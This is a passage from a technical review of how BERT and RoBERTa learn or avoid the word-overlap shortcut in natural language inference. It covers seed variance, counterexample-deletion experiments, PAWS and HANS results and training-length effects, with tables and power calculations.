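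The random seed matters much less for other constructions. No BERT-base run got more than 4% of the passives right, or more than 3% of the pairs where the hypothesis is the clause outside a conditional (*Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned* does not entail *The doctors resigned*). The seed makes a large difference mainly where the average model is already right some of the time. For example, when the hypothesis is the clause introduced by a word like *if* or *unless*, accuracy averaged 41% and ranged from 14% to 70% across runs.

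The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the output layer's initial weights from the effect of the order of the training examples. A run might do well because its initial weights were favourable, or because the counterexamples appeared at a useful point in training. Separating the two effects would require holding one factor fixed while varying the other.

### Many solutions with similar loss

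McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that the training loss, the measure of error that fine-tuning reduces, has many low points where training could equally well settle. Each is a different setting of the model's weights. Some correspond to models that rely on word overlap and others to models that use more grammar. MNLI contains so few counterexamples that both kinds fit it about equally well, and small chance differences early in training could determine which kind a run produces. As remedies, they propose models with a stronger built-in preference for some solutions, or training data that covers more constructions, so that ignoring grammar increases the loss more.

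Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, tested part of this explanation on the same 100 models. A fine-tuned BERT is a long list of numbers, so one can blend two models, A and B, by averaging their weights:

blend = α × A + (1 − α) × B, with α between 0 and 1

If both models lie in the same basin of the loss landscape, the blends between them should also have low loss. If the loss rises between the two models, a barrier separates them. Its height is the largest amount, over all values of α, by which the blend's loss exceeds the average of the two models' losses, weighted in the same proportions as the blend.

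Juneja and colleagues took the five best and five worst models on the lexical-overlap non-entailment pairs and measured the MNLI loss along straight lines between their weights. The loss usually rose between a good model and a bad one, forming a barrier, but there was little or no barrier between two good models or two bad ones. They then grouped the models by these barriers, without using any HANS data. A model's position relative to the two resulting clusters predicted its lexical-overlap accuracy far better than its sharpness did. Sharpness is how steeply the loss rises around a solution, and it is a common but disputed explanation of why some networks generalize better.

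These results support the idea that the runs settle into different kinds of solution, but they suggest a small number of basins rather than the many separate minima in the original explanation. Models also vary within each basin, with those near the boundary of the better cluster behaving a little more like those in the worse one. The two clusters differ somewhat in MNLI accuracy, so the solutions aren't quite equivalent on ordinary data.

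"Better" also applies only to the lexical-overlap pairs. Models that did well on the constituent non-entailment pairs tended to be in the cluster that did badly on lexical overlap. Juneja and colleagues interpret one cluster as using shortcuts that depend on some information about sentence structure, and the other as treating a sentence more like an unordered set of words. If they are right, some of the variation between seeds comes from models using different shortcuts, and a high lexical-overlap score doesn't show that a model uses none.

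The test uses only straight lines, so a barrier doesn't prove that a model is enclosed on every side. Earlier work on other networks found that curved paths of nearly constant loss generally connect trained models. The best evidence that runs get stuck comes from another task, deciding whether two questions on Quora are duplicates. Models near the boundary of the worse cluster sometimes drifted towards the better one as fine-tuning continued, while those near the worse cluster's centre moved further in. Juneja and colleagues did not report tracking MNLI models in this way.

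### Repeating the pretraining as well

All 100 runs shared one set of pretrained weights, and McCoy, Min and Linzen guessed that repeating the pretraining would make the results vary more. Sellam and colleagues tested this with 25 copies of BERT-base that differ in initial weights and the order of the pretraining text. They fine-tuned each copy five times on MNLI and counted how often two models gave the same answer.

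| Test pairs | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 93.6% | 90.1% |
| HANS, all | 92.2% | 88.1% |
| HANS, non-entailment | 88.3% | 81.9% |

On the HANS non-entailment pairs, two models disagreed 11.7% of the time when only the fine-tuning seed differed and 18.1% of the time when the pretraining seed differed too. The fine-tuning seed alone produces about 65% as much disagreement as both seeds together, and the proportion is the same on MNLI (6.4% against 9.9%). Sellam and colleagues stress that the pretraining seed matters more on HANS. It does add more percentage points of disagreement there, but only because disagreement is nearly twice as common on HANS in both comparisons.

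The copies disagreed on individual pairs, and their accuracy on the non-entailment half also varied by nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining seed. Tu and colleagues found that RoBERTa-base scored about 23 points higher than BERT-base on the same half. That gap is only slightly larger than the one that changing BERT's pretraining seed can produce, so some of it could be luck in pretraining.

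Sellam and colleagues also compared one million pretraining steps with two million, using five of the copies. The comparison isolates the effect of longer pretraining because each model continued on the same text with the same settings. MNLI accuracy rose from 83.7% to 84.4%, a statistically significant increase (p < 0.001). They found no clear change on two smaller tasks, one on entailment and one on paraphrase. They did not report HANS accuracy for this comparison, but it could be measured from the 28 intermediate versions they released of each of the five models, saved between 20,000 and two million steps.

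### The spread in RoBERTa

For his master's thesis, *Random Seed Influence on Language Model Generalizability*, Diender (2023) repeated the 100-run experiment with 30 copies of RoBERTa-base. He matched the settings of the BERT runs, including the three epochs, and compared his results with their published outputs. RoBERTa averaged 86% on MNLI, also with little variation. The table shows percent accuracy on non-entailment pairs, with standard deviations in parentheses.

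| Pairs | BERT mean | RoBERTa mean | RoBERTa range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | 19 (17) | 91 (6) | 67–99 |
| Prepositional phrase | 41 (18) | 83 (5) | 67–90 |
| Relative clause | 33 (14) | 77 (6) | 57–86 |
| Conjunction | 45 (15) | 67 (8) | 53–82 |
| Passive | 1 (1) | 18 (10) | 1–41 |
| Subsequence: relative clause on subject | 7 (4) | 46 (9) | 31–65 |
| Constituent: clause under *if* or *unless* | 41 (12) | 60 (10) | 39–91 |
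| Constituent: adverb such as *probably* | 6 (4) | 17 (10) | 4–37 |

The spread narrows for four of the five lexical-overlap constructions. Some of this is a ceiling effect, because models that average 91% can't score much higher. But accuracy on the conjunctions averages only 67%, which leaves room to vary in both directions, and the standard deviation still falls from 15 to 8. On the swaps, the worst of the 30 RoBERTa models scored slightly higher than the best of the 100 BERT models, so luck in fine-tuning can't explain that difference.

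On other constructions, the spread is wider for RoBERTa than for BERT, growing from 1 to 10 points on passives and more than doubling on adverbs and on relative clauses attached to the subject. Nearly every BERT model fails on these constructions, while some RoBERTa models partly succeed. With RoBERTa, the variation between seeds thus seems to have moved to harder constructions without disappearing.

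Two BERT models shared about two-thirds of their MNLI errors, while two RoBERTa models shared only about half. Diender concludes that the seed influences RoBERTa's strategy more than BERT's, but doesn't have more influence on how well RoBERTa generalizes. All 30 RoBERTa runs started from the same pretrained model, so they don't show how much results vary between pretraining runs.

### How many runs a five-point difference needs

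Suppose a researcher changes the training data and wants to know whether accuracy on the lexical-overlap non-entailment pairs moves by five points. She fine-tunes n models with the change and n without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d at the usual 5% significance level, when runs have a standard deviation of s, she needs roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d² ≈ 15.7 × s² / d²

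For BERT-base, the standard deviation s is 12, so n = 15.7 × 144 / 25 ≈ 91 runs on each side. Because n depends on the square of s, it varies a lot from one construction to another.

| Model and pairs | Standard deviation | Runs per side |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, subject-object swap | 17 | 182 |
| BERT-base, all lexical overlap | 12 | 91 |
| BERT-base, all constituent | 4 | 11 |
| RoBERTa-base, passive | 10 | 63 |
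| RoBERTa-base, conjunction | 8 | 41 |
| RoBERTa-base, subject-object swap | 6 | 23 |

The formula assumes that the change doesn't affect the spread, and it slightly underestimates the smallest numbers. It also applies only to fine-tuning from one set of pretrained weights.

With five runs per side, a common choice in this literature, the smallest difference that can be reliably detected for BERT-base on lexical-overlap pairs is about 21 points. With one run per side, chance alone gives the difference a standard deviation of 17 points. The 72-point gap between BERT and RoBERTa on subject-object swaps is large enough to detect even with one run per side, but a five-point effect would be indistinguishable from chance variation.

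## Removing the counterexamples from MNLI

BERT and RoBERTa learned NLI from the same MNLI pairs, so comparing them can't show how much the counterexamples helped either model. Tu and colleagues tested this by deleting counterexamples and fine-tuning again. They thought pretraining helps a model learn more from the few unusual pairs in its fine-tuning data. This went against a common view that the variety of text in pretraining lets a model handle kinds of NLI pair that are absent from that data. If Tu and colleagues are right, a pretrained model should lose its advantage on HANS once the counterexamples are deleted.

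### The deletion procedure

The experiment starts by measuring the word overlap of every contradiction and neutral pair in the training set:

overlap = (hypothesis words that also occur in the premise) / (all hypothesis words)

With the premise *The doctor paid the actor*, the hypothesis *The actor paid the doctor* has an overlap of 100%, and *The doctor paid the lawyer* has an overlap of 4/5, or 80%. Tu and colleagues sorted the non-entailment pairs from highest to lowest overlap, deleted a growing number from the top of the list, and fine-tuned both sizes of BERT and RoBERTa on the remaining data, including all the entailment pairs. As a control, they deleted the same number of training pairs at random.

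The largest deletion removed 6.4% of all the training data, which is far more than the few dozen pairs that the published paper's phrase "6.4% of counterexamples" could be read to mean. He He, one of the paper's authors, shows the same graphs in the talk *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (2022), where the axis gives the percentage of all training data removed. The table converts these percentages into pairs, and its last two columns show how many of the 727 non-entailment pairs with 100% overlap would remain.

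| Training data removed | Pairs removed | Left after deletion by overlap | Left after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 393 | 334 | about 726 |
| 0.4% | 1,571 | 0 | about 724 |
| 1.6% | 6,283 | 0 | about 715 |
| 6.4% | 25,133 | 0 | about 680 |

With nothing removed, overall HANS accuracy ranged from 62.5% for BERT-base to 77.1% for RoBERTa-large. All four models got significantly worse as more examples were deleted by overlap, while random deletion left their accuracy about the same. With 6.4% deleted by overlap, most of the pretrained models scored close to 50%, as poorly as models without pretraining, probably because they had gone back to answering "entailment" almost every time. A fall to 50% is a drop of 12.5 points for BERT-base and 24.1 for RoBERTa-base, so the deletion removes most of the difference between them.

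Differences between random seeds can't explain such large drops. If the runs vary as much after deletion as before, five runs on each training set are enough to detect a change in overall accuracy of about six points for BERT-base and about three for RoBERTa-large.

RoBERTa-large held up better than the other models, but the advantage was small and comes from a single pretrained model. RoBERTa-large may have learned something from pretraining that doesn't depend on the counterexamples, or it may have learned more from the less obvious ones that remained.

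### Why the counts differ

The 727 pairs make up about 0.2% of MNLI. McCoy and colleagues counted only 261 for what appears to be the same condition. Neither paper states a counting rule that would explain the difference. It could come from the treatment of capital letters, punctuation or repeated words, but this is a guess.

A third count doesn't resolve the disagreement. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, report 782 such pairs in a subset of about 66,000 MNLI training pairs, which is more than Tu and colleagues found in the whole dataset. The disagreement has little effect on the deletion experiment, because the number of pairs removed by the 0.4% point exceeds all three counts.

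### The contrast with paraphrase data

Tu and colleagues ran the same four models on a second task, deciding whether two questions are paraphrases. The training data, Quora Question Pairs (QQP), has about 364,000 pairs, and models can learn a similar shortcut from it, that two questions with the same words mean the same thing. The shortcut gives the right answer for *Bangkok vs Shanghai?* and *Shanghai vs Bangkok?*, but not for *Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?* and *Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?*, a pair from PAWS, which is a test set for this shortcut.

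| Model | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, no pretraining | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.0 | 39.5 |

Pretraining added six to eight points on QQP but almost nothing on PAWS, where BERT-base did worse than the same model without pretraining. This version of PAWS has only 677 pairs, so sampling alone gives each score a standard error of nearly two points. RoBERTa-large's scores also varied a lot between seeds.

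QQP does contain counterexamples. Tu and colleagues found 247 non-paraphrase pairs in which both questions have the same words, or about one pair in 1,500, roughly a third of the rate in MNLI. The PAWS sentences are also harder than those in HANS. They average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2, and their parse trees are about one and a half times as tall. When the researchers fine-tuned models directly on 11,990 examples from each test set, accuracy on HANS quickly reached 100%, while accuracy on PAWS rose slowly toward 90%. BERT-base and RoBERTa-base also did worse on PAWS as the sentences got longer and their parse trees taller.

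They conclude that pretraining works the same way in both tasks, by helping models learn from counterexamples, but that a harder pattern needs more counterexamples than QQP provides. The PAWS results are evidence against the idea that pretraining on a lot of text is enough to stop a model from relying on word overlap. They are weaker evidence for the role of counterexamples, because HANS and PAWS also differ in the task and the difficulty of the sentences. A model that relied only on grammar learned in pretraining might also do well on the short HANS sentences and badly on the long PAWS ones.

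### Training on several datasets at once

Another way to test the role of counterexamples is multi-task learning, which trains one pretrained model on several datasets together, with a separate output layer for each. Tu and colleagues combined MNLI with QQP, 60,000 PAWS pairs and SNLI, an older NLI dataset of about 549,000 pairs. For the paraphrase task, they combined QQP with MNLI, SNLI and HANS. The table gives accuracy in percent, including results on a second version of PAWS that uses sentences from Wikipedia.

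| Test set | Model | One dataset | Several datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | BERT-base | 62.5 | 68.2 |
| HANS | RoBERTa-base | 74.1 | 72.8 |
| HANS | RoBERTa-large | 77.1 | 75.7 |
| PAWS (Quora) | BERT-base | 36.1 | 45.9 |
| PAWS (Quora) | RoBERTa-base | 42.6 | 51.7 |
| PAWS (Wikipedia) | BERT-base | 46.9 | 52.0 |
| PAWS (Wikipedia) | RoBERTa-base | 49.6 | 57.7 |

On HANS, the extra datasets helped BERT-base but neither RoBERTa model. The researchers suggest that RoBERTa can already learn what it needs from the counterexamples in MNLI. On PAWS, both base models improved.

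The auxiliary sets that target the shortcut were not especially useful. Leaving out PAWS lowered BERT-base's HANS score by 3.6 points, while leaving out the ordinary QQP data lowered it by 5.0. In the paraphrase task, leaving out HANS lowered the PAWS score by only 0.6 points, while leaving out MNLI lowered it by 3.6.

Tu and colleagues then deleted counterexamples from one dataset at a time and retrained BERT-base on the full mixture for the paraphrase task.

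| Removed from the training mixture | PAWS accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.9 | – |
| 228 counterexamples from QQP | 38.2 | −7.7 |
| 228 random pairs from QQP | 44.3 | −1.6 |
| 727 counterexamples from MNLI | 44.3 | −1.6 |
| 727 random pairs from MNLI | 45.0 | −0.9 |

Deleting 228 counterexamples from QQP, about 0.06% of its pairs, lowered accuracy by 6.1 points more than deleting 228 random pairs. (The researchers count 247 counterexamples elsewhere in the paper and don't explain the difference.) Deleting the MNLI counterexamples had little effect. The additional datasets therefore seem to help more by letting the model learn from the counterexamples already in QQP than by supplying useful new ones.

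This deletion is much better targeted than the one on MNLI because it removes only pairs with complete overlap. Without the 228 pairs, the multi-task model scored 38.2%, only slightly above the 36.1% of BERT-base trained on QQP alone. Tu and colleagues take this as a sign that most of the multi-task gain depends on those pairs. But the comparison lacks a control, because the 36.1% model was still trained on the 228 pairs. If removing them would also have lowered its score by several points, multi-task learning would still help without them. The test also concerns paraphrases, and Tu and colleagues report no equivalent test for HANS.

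### Gains by type of pair

If models learn from counterexamples to resist the shortcut, they should improve most on the kinds of HANS pair that resemble MNLI's counterexamples. Of the 727 pairs, 85% (about 618) are lexical-overlap cases, which leaves only about 109 for the subsequence and constituent heuristics together. The smaller count by McCoy and colleagues is less lopsided. Of their 261 pairs, 189 (72%) fit only the lexical-overlap heuristic, 14 fit the subsequence heuristic but not the constituent one, and 58 fit all three.

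Tu and colleagues point out that RoBERTa and multi-task learning both bring their largest gains on the lexical-overlap pairs. The differences in overall accuracy, in points, are:

| Comparison | Lexical overlap | Constituent | Subsequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base instead of BERT-base | +12.7 | +10.9 | +11.2 |
| Several datasets, BERT-base | +13.7 | +2.8 | +0.4 |
| Several datasets, RoBERTa-base | +1.8 | −5.2 | −0.4 |

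The pattern predicted by the counterexample account appears in multi-task BERT-base but is very weak in RoBERTa. RoBERTa-base's gain on lexical overlap is less than two points larger than its other gains, which could easily be chance, since standard deviations across seeds are as high as five points. RoBERTa improved about as much on the constructions with around a hundred counterexamples as on those with around six hundred.

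RoBERTa-base had little room left to improve on the lexical-overlap pairs, which may hide part of the expected difference. It might also have learned from the lexical-overlap counterexamples to rely less on overlap in general, and applied this to the other constructions. If neither explanation holds, some of its improvement must come from pretraining in a way that isn't limited by the number of matching counterexamples. The results by category can't distinguish between these explanations, so they support the counterexample account less firmly for RoBERTa than for multi-task learning.

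### What else the deletion changes

Tu and colleagues report that HANS accuracy gets worse as they remove more pairs, falling to near chance (50%) at the 6.4% point, when they have removed 25,133 pairs. At least 24,000 of these are not among the 727, and their hypotheses each contain at least one word that the premise lacks. If only the 727 pairs mattered, accuracy should stop falling once they are gone, which happens before the 0.4% point. "Counterexample" therefore has a broader meaning in this experiment than in the count of 727.

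The deletion also makes the shortcut more accurate on the training data. By the count of McCoy and colleagues, "entailment" is the right answer for 89% of the MNLI pairs with complete overlap. After the deletion, it is right for all of them, and it is right more often for pairs with slightly less overlap as well. Random deletion leaves these proportions almost unchanged, so it controls for the amount of training data but not for the strength of the correlation between overlap and entailment. (The balance of labels hardly changes. Entailment rises from about 33% to 36% of the training set.)

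The fall has two possible explanations. The deleted pairs may have taught the model how particular constructions affect meaning, for example that swapping subject and object can change the label. Or they may only have kept the shortcut from being right every time, so that training favored using grammar the model had already learned. A pair such as *The doctor paid the actor* and *The doctor paid the lawyer* teaches nothing about subjects and objects, but it does show that four matching words out of five don't guarantee entailment. Most pairs in the large deletion are like this, so the second explanation seems better for the later part of the fall.

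Deleting every counterexample with 100% overlap makes the correlation between overlap and entailment perfect among the remaining full-overlap pairs, whatever else is removed. At that level of overlap, the effect of losing the counterexamples therefore can't be separated from the effect of a stronger correlation. A fairer control would keep the correlation the same by deleting high-overlap pairs of all three labels in proportion, but it could work only at lower overlap or if some counterexamples were kept.

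Rajaee and colleagues provide some evidence of how the correlation affects a model, using very little training data. They put a blank between the premise and the hypothesis and had BERT fill it with *yes*, *maybe* or *no*. Before any fine-tuning, BERT got 57.5% of the HANS entailment pairs and 53.1% of the non-entailment pairs right, so it showed no strong preference for either answer. After fine-tuning on sets of 32 ordinary MNLI examples, it got 98.3% of the entailment pairs and 3.3% of the non-entailment pairs right. With 512 examples, the figures were 100% and 0.1%.

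In a second version, they balanced the labels at each of four levels of word overlap. This reduced the preference for "entailment" but didn't remove it. At the largest size, non-entailment accuracy was 15.8% instead of 0.1%, with a spread of 16.5 points between runs. The model thus picks up the shortcut during fine-tuning, and the correlation in the training sample affects how strongly it does so. The result before fine-tuning calls for some caution, because BERT scored only 42% on MNLI at that point and could hardly do the task.

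*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* gives a reason to doubt that breaking the correlation between overlap and label is enough. In one experiment, RoBERTa-large was trained only on MNLI pairs with more than 80% overlap, with equal numbers of each label, so overlap did not predict the label. It then did badly on pairs with less than 20% overlap, especially the entailment ones. High-overlap and low-overlap pairs require different knowledge. A high-overlap pair may require knowing that *whole* and *entire* mean the same, while a low-overlap pair may require knowing that northern Canada is cold. On this view, balancing the data helps because the model learns more from the rarer kinds of example, which matches the first interpretation of the deletion experiment. Both this effect and the broken correlation probably contribute.

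### Deleting counterexamples from a second round of training

Rajaee and colleagues also tested how much counterexamples matter, and came to the opposite conclusion from Tu and colleagues. They started from a method that fine-tunes a model on all of MNLI and then trains it further on about 66,000 "forgettable" pairs. These are pairs that a simple model without access to word order either never got right during training or got right at some point and later got wrong. The second round of training raised HANS accuracy considerably. Rajaee and colleagues then removed different groups of pairs from the second round only. The table gives accuracy on the HANS non-entailment pairs.

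| Second round of training | Pairs deleted | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.3 | 48.2 |
| All forgettable pairs | 0 | 55.9 | 69.7 |
| Without non-entailment pairs at 100% overlap | 782 | 50.3 | 66.1 |
| Without non-entailment pairs at 80% or more | 6,350 | 51.1 | 60.8 |
| Without entailment pairs at 20% or less | 1,801 | 55.4 | 68.7 |
| Without entailment pairs at 0% | 482 | 55.5 | 69.5 |

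Rajaee and colleagues conclude that counterexamples are not the main reason the method works, and most of the gain did remain when they were left out of the second round. But the models had already seen every counterexample for three epochs in the first round. The experiment therefore shows that a model can benefit from a second round without seeing them again, but not what would happen to a model that never saw them, which the earlier deletion tested.

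The counterexamples also mattered more in the second round than the small change in overall accuracy would imply. For RoBERTa-base, deleting the 6,350 pairs lowered overall HANS accuracy by only half a point, from 78.9% to 78.4%. But non-entailment accuracy fell by 8.9 points and entailment accuracy rose by 7.8, as the model shifted back towards predicting "entailment". The fall was about 40% of the second round's gain on non-entailment pairs. For BERT-base, deleting just the 782 full-overlap pairs removed about a fifth of the corresponding gain. Deleting low-overlap entailment pairs lowered accuracy by at most one point in either model.

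These results suggest that counterexamples have an effect well out of proportion to their number, but that training on other difficult pairs, with lower overlap, also reduces models' reliance on the shortcut. This is consistent with the continued fall in the first experiment after the 727 pairs had been removed.

### High overlap and complete overlap

If models learn from MNLI's counterexamples, they should at least do well on similar pairs from MNLI itself. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* compares HANS with MNLI development pairs that have more than 80% overlap, and reports that BERT-base and RoBERTa-large both do well on the MNLI pairs.

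| Non-entailment accuracy | HANS | MNLI, high overlap |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12.9 | 82.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 56.2 | 93.6 |

RoBERTa-large leads BERT-base by 43 points on HANS but by only 11 on the MNLI pairs. If HANS is harder because its constructions are rare in MNLI, a model can learn from MNLI's counterexamples and still fail on HANS, since both sets of pairs have high overlap but differ in grammar. Much of the improvement on HANS would then come from better handling of these constructions, which models most likely learned during pretraining.

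However, the MNLI pairs in this comparison have high overlap, while HANS pairs have complete overlap, and this difference seems to matter a great deal. Rajaee and colleagues took models fine-tuned on MNLI and tested them on SNLI pairs grouped by overlap.

| Overlap in SNLI, non-entailment pairs | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13.3 | 17.6 |
| 80% to just under 100% | 83.0 | 92.7 |
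| 60% to just under 80% | 86.2 | 84.5 |
| 0% | 95.2 | 93.6 |

Accuracy is about 70 points or more lower on the first group than on the second. When a pair has slightly less than complete overlap, the new word often reveals the answer. For example, one SNLI premise describes two men in wheelchairs reaching for a basketball, and the hypothesis has two women instead. A model can reject the hypothesis because "women" doesn't match "men", without working out who did what to whom. In the high-overlap part of MNLI, pairs like this probably outnumber those with complete overlap. Among the forgettable pairs, only 782 of the 6,350 high-overlap non-entailment pairs had 100% overlap. The 93.6% score is therefore weak evidence of how RoBERTa-large handles complete overlap outside HANS.

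Rare constructions still matter within HANS. The 100 BERT-base runs averaged 45% on conjunctions and 1% on passives, and overlap can't explain that difference because all HANS pairs have complete overlap.

The SNLI figures also give reason to doubt RoBERTa's improvement. In the same set of experiments, RoBERTa-base beat BERT-base by 19 points on the HANS non-entailment pairs, 48.2% to 29.3%, but by only 4 points on the SNLI pairs with complete overlap. RoBERTa may handle the constructions in HANS better but still treat complete overlap in ordinary sentences as a sign of entailment almost as often as BERT does. Alternatively, some SNLI labels may be wrong. Rajaee and colleagues warn that SNLI has noisy examples, especially in small groups such as this one. If workers wrongly marked many of these pairs as non-entailment, a model that classified them correctly would also score badly, and the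 4-point gap would mean very little.

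## Longer fine-tuning in small and large models

Tu and colleagues tested BERT-base after every epoch of fine-tuning. Its accuracy on the MNLI development set levelled off around the third epoch, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. They describe the HANS improvement as more than 30%. This is presumably a relative figure, because a 30-point rise from 50% would put BERT-base above RoBERTa-large's 77.1%.

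They also tracked the training loss. The loss on a pair is −log(p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the right label, so it approaches zero as p approaches 1. For this comparison they counted every non-entailment pair with at least 80% word overlap as a counterexample, a much larger group than the 727 pairs with complete overlap. The loss on these pairs fell more slowly than the average and took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. On development pairs of the same kind, accuracy levelled off around epoch 10, compared with about epoch 5 for the whole development set. So between epochs 10 and 15, BERT-base was still fitting the counterexamples in its training data without improving on new ones, which looks like memorization.

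Tu and colleagues took their final scores from the epoch with the best MNLI accuracy. MNLI accuracy hardly changes while HANS accuracy is still climbing, so that choice is close to random with respect to HANS. This may be one reason BERT-base's HANS scores varied so much between seeds.

The gain from longer training seems to come almost entirely from the lexical overlap pairs in HANS. Given its non-entailment scores, the 2019 BERT-base could have averaged at most 58% on lexical overlap, 52% on subsequence and 58% on constituent pairs across entailment and non-entailment examples. The BERT-base that Tu and colleagues trained averaged 75.8%, 52.7% and 59.1%. Most of the counterexamples in MNLI are also lexical overlap pairs. The two studies used different training code, so training length may not be the only cause.

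*Generalization in NLI* tests the same models after each of the first four epochs and also finds that improving HANS accuracy requires longer fine-tuning. It cites Tu and colleagues for a stronger claim, that longer fine-tuning doesn't help without the HANS-like pairs. Their deletion runs support this, since models trained for up to 20 epochs still ended near 50%. But they didn't publish epoch-by-epoch curves for the reduced training sets, and the model version they kept could have come from an early epoch.

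Curves from single runs need some caution. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, fine-tuned each of several models with ten seeds and tested it every 500 updates. MNLI accuracy followed a smooth curve, while HANS accuracy fluctuated throughout training. They trace this to correlation between the test examples:

variance of accuracy = (sum of each pair's variance + sum of covariances between pairs) / N²

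HANS has 30,000 pairs but only 30 templates, so a small change in the model can flip its answers to many similar pairs at once. The covariances between pairs then outweigh the variances of the individual pairs, and results are much less stable than the size of the test set would suggest.

Their BERT-base, trained on MNLI and SNLI combined, averaged 62.3% on HANS, almost the same as the 62.5% that Tu and colleagues got. Judging by its 117 checkpoints, the model made only about two passes over the data, so a model can reach this score without many passes over MNLI. The larger dataset gave the model more updates per pass, and SNLI contains counterexamples of its own.

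### Why the exceptions come later

A small calculation shows how gradient descent can fit the majority pattern first. In MNLI, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 entailment pairs and 261 non-entailment pairs with complete overlap. Suppose a model uses only the complete overlap, so it gives "entailment" the same probability p for all 2,419 pairs. Each entailment pair pushes p up in proportion to the remaining error, 1 − p, and each non-entailment pair pushes it down in proportion to p.

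| p | Total push up | Total push down |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2,158 × 0.50 = 1,079 | 261 × 0.50 ≈ 131 |
| 0.89 | 2,158 × 0.108 ≈ 233 | 261 × 0.892 ≈ 233 |

At first the push towards the shortcut is eight times stronger than the push against it. At p ≈ 0.89, each counterexample contributes about eight times as much to the gradient as each entailment pair, so the two pushes cancel. The model then can't reduce its loss further by relying more or less on overlap. It can do so only by using another feature that separates counterexamples from entailment pairs, such as word order.

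Progress on the other feature is slow, though, because the model already fits most pairs fairly well. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, calculated the slowdown for a simplified case. If the shortcut is right for a share λ of the examples and the network has fully learned it, the average remaining error is

λ(1 − λ) + (1 − λ)λ = 2λ(1 − λ)

Without the correlation it would be 1/2, so the correlation multiplies the gradient on the true feature by 4λ(1 − λ). This leaves 39% of the normal gradient when λ = 0.89 and 4% when λ = 0.99.

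Qiu and colleagues also explain why networks learn the shortcut first even when the true feature predicts the label perfectly. In one experiment, the inputs were strings of +1s and −1s, the label was the product of the values at ten positions, and the shortcut was the product of the values at four others. The gradient at the start of training shrinks rapidly with the number of positions a feature combines, so the networks learned the four-position shortcut first. These small networks still learned the true feature eventually, even with λ = 0.99.

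LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved a related result for a two-layer network in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. The label depends on whether two inputs differ, a third input serves as the shortcut, and the rest are irrelevant. Suppose the share of counterexamples shrinks towards zero fast enough as the number of irrelevant inputs grows. Then, after enough training to learn the true rule if there were no shortcut, the network gets almost every ordinary example right and almost every counterexample wrong. If the share stays constant, their preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the rule.

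These networks start from random weights and see new examples at every step, whereas BERT has already learned much grammar in pretraining and sees the same few hundred counterexamples repeatedly. The order of learning may also be less clear-cut in language. Qiu and colleagues found that a network learns both features at the same time when both build up from simple parts to complex ones.

In both studies the network kept the shortcut after learning the true feature. An experiment in *Generalization in NLI* suggests that language models do something similar. After four epochs of fine-tuning, Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers took the MNLI training pairs on which the models were least confident and changed random characters in 30% of the content words. Accuracy rose by 12 to 36 points on the entailment pairs and fell by 8 to 29 points on the contradictions, for both BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, even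 though this corruption reduces word overlap and so might be expected to make a model answer "entailment" less often. Bhargava and colleagues suggest that corruption destroys the subtle evidence for non-entailment, which the models learned slowly, and that the models then rely on the remaining overlap.

Nor does more training rescue every run, as Juneja and colleagues found for BERT models trained on paraphrases.

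### Accuracy after one epoch and after six

Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, compared training lengths across both sizes of BERT and RoBERTa. They fine-tuned each model on MNLI six times, with six seeds and two learning rates, and tested it after one epoch and after six. Their test is the lexical-overlap part of HANS, with 5,000 entailment and 5,000 non-entailment pairs. They summarize it with a heuristic score, HEUR:

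HEUR = accuracy where the heuristic works − accuracy where it fails

HEUR is 100 for a model that always answers "entailment" and 0 for a perfect model. The table gives medians of the six runs.

| Model | Epoch | MNLI | Entailment | Non-entailment | HEUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 93.7 |
| | 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 18.5 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9 | 91.1 | 27.6 | 63.5 |
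| | 6 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 14.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9 | 99.4 | 9.7 | 89.7 |
| | 6 | 87.1 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 21.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 18.4 |
| | 6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 4.2 |

(RoBERTa-large's last HEUR differs from 99.6 − 92.4 = 7.2, probably because the median of a difference need not equal the difference of two medians.)

Five more epochs add at most 1.5 points on MNLI but between 11 and 67 points on the non-entailment pairs. RoBERTa-large gets more of these pairs right after one epoch than RoBERTa-base does after six. Bandel and colleagues conclude that models adopt the overlap heuristic early in training and abandon it later.

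Part of the difference may come from the learning rate rather than the number of passes. The learning rate fell steadily over the six epochs and was still at nearly 90% of its peak for the epoch-1 models. A run planned to last one epoch would have finished with a learning rate near zero and might have scored differently.

### Learning compared with a shift in answers

Between one and six epochs of fine-tuning, BERT-base's accuracy rose 39.9 points on the non-entailment pairs, from 3.6% to 43.5%, but fell 35.3 points on the entailment pairs, from 97.3% to 62.0%. Its mean accuracy rose only from about 50% to 53%. RoBERTa-base gained 67.1 points on the non-entailment pairs and lost only 1.4 on the entailment pairs, so its mean rose from about 55% to 87%.

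HEUR can't distinguish these two cases, because it depends only on how often a model answers "entailment":

share of "entailment" answers = 50% + HEUR / 2

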